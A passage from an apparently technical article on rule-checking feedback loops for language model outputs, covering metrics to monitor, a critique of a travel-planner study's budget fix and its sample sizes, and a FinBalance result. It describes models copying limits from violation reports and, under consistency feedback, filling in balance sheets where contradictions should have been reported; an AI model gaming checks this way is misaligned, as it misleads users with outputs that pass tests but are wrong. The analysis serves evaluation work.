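| Rejections by each rule | A rule that never rejects anything may be broken, and one that rejects constantly may be too strict |
| Retries for each accepted step | Cost, and which outputs to audit first |
| Rejected steps that the model later repaired | Whether the violation reports work |
| Abandoned runs and the reason | Dead ends, conflicting rules, crashes or a retry limit that is too low |
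| Variety of first proposals and of accepted outputs | Whether the loop narrows what the model writes |

A ledger can pass an accuracy test and still be repetitive, so variety needs its own measurements, such as the number of different merchants and the spread of amounts. If, for example, 2% of first proposals but 15% of accepted purchases fall within $5 of the remaining credit, the model is probably copying the maximum from the violation report.

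### A budget fix that damaged the plan

Fixing a violation of one constraint can also break another. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) added a program that scores GPT-4o's trip plans and has costly items replaced with cheaper ones. They tested the budget part alone on TravelPlanner, where a plan counts as a final pass only if it meets every constraint.

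| | Before | After the budget fix |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that passed everything | 25% | 35% |
| Plans that met all hard constraints | 50% | 60% |
| Plans that met all common-sense constraints | 35% | 35% |
| Individual common-sense constraints met | 88.9% | 81.1% |

The final pass rate rose by ten points, while the share of common-sense constraints met fell by almost eight. The share of plans with no common-sense errors stayed the same, so the additional errors were probably mostly in plans that were already failing, where they couldn't lower the final pass rate. A traveller who had to repair such a plan would still notice them. Switching to a cheaper hotel or restaurant may have caused these errors, since the hotel can have a minimum stay and the restaurant may already be in the plan.

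These figures may come from a small sample. The table doesn't give its size, but the scores for individual constraints suggest 100 plans. Each plan has eight common-sense constraints, and the unrounded score of 88.875% is exactly 711 out of 800. The whole-plan rates are all multiples of 5%, which would also fit a sample of 20, with the final pass rate rising from five plans to seven. But 20 plans would have 160 constraints, and 88.875% of 160 isn't a whole number. Even with 100 plans, the final pass rate would have risen by ten plans, and a difference at least that large between two independent samples would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

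The baseline's final pass rate is also inconsistent. The same unrefined system scores 25% in one table and 20% in another, although its other four scores are identical. This five-point difference is half the size of the reported gain.

The scoring program may also accept plans that go over budget. A plan exactly on budget gets 90 budget points, one more than 30% over gets none, and a plan needs only 60 to be acceptable. If the points fall evenly as overspending rises, a plan 10% over budget still gets 60. The program would then be treating the budget as a preference rather than a hard constraint, unless another part of the score penalizes overspending.

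When Nimasha and colleagues had the program work on all constraints instead of only the budget, the share of common-sense constraints met rose to 91.9% and the final pass rate to 45%. The same doubts about sample size apply, but one would expect this result from a loop that rechecks every rule after each change.

FinBalance reports a similar trade-off. In one experiment, Tumpati and colleagues told models where their balance sheet disagreed with their own entries and allowed one revision. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. But 23 of the document bundles in the test set contained deliberate contradictions, and for those the right response was to report the problem and leave the balance sheet empty. After the feedback, smaller models did this for 3 to 12 fewer of the 23 bundles, a drop of 13 to 52 percentage points. The feedback concerned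 only whether the figures agreed, so it may have led these models to supply a consistent balance sheet when they should have left it empty.
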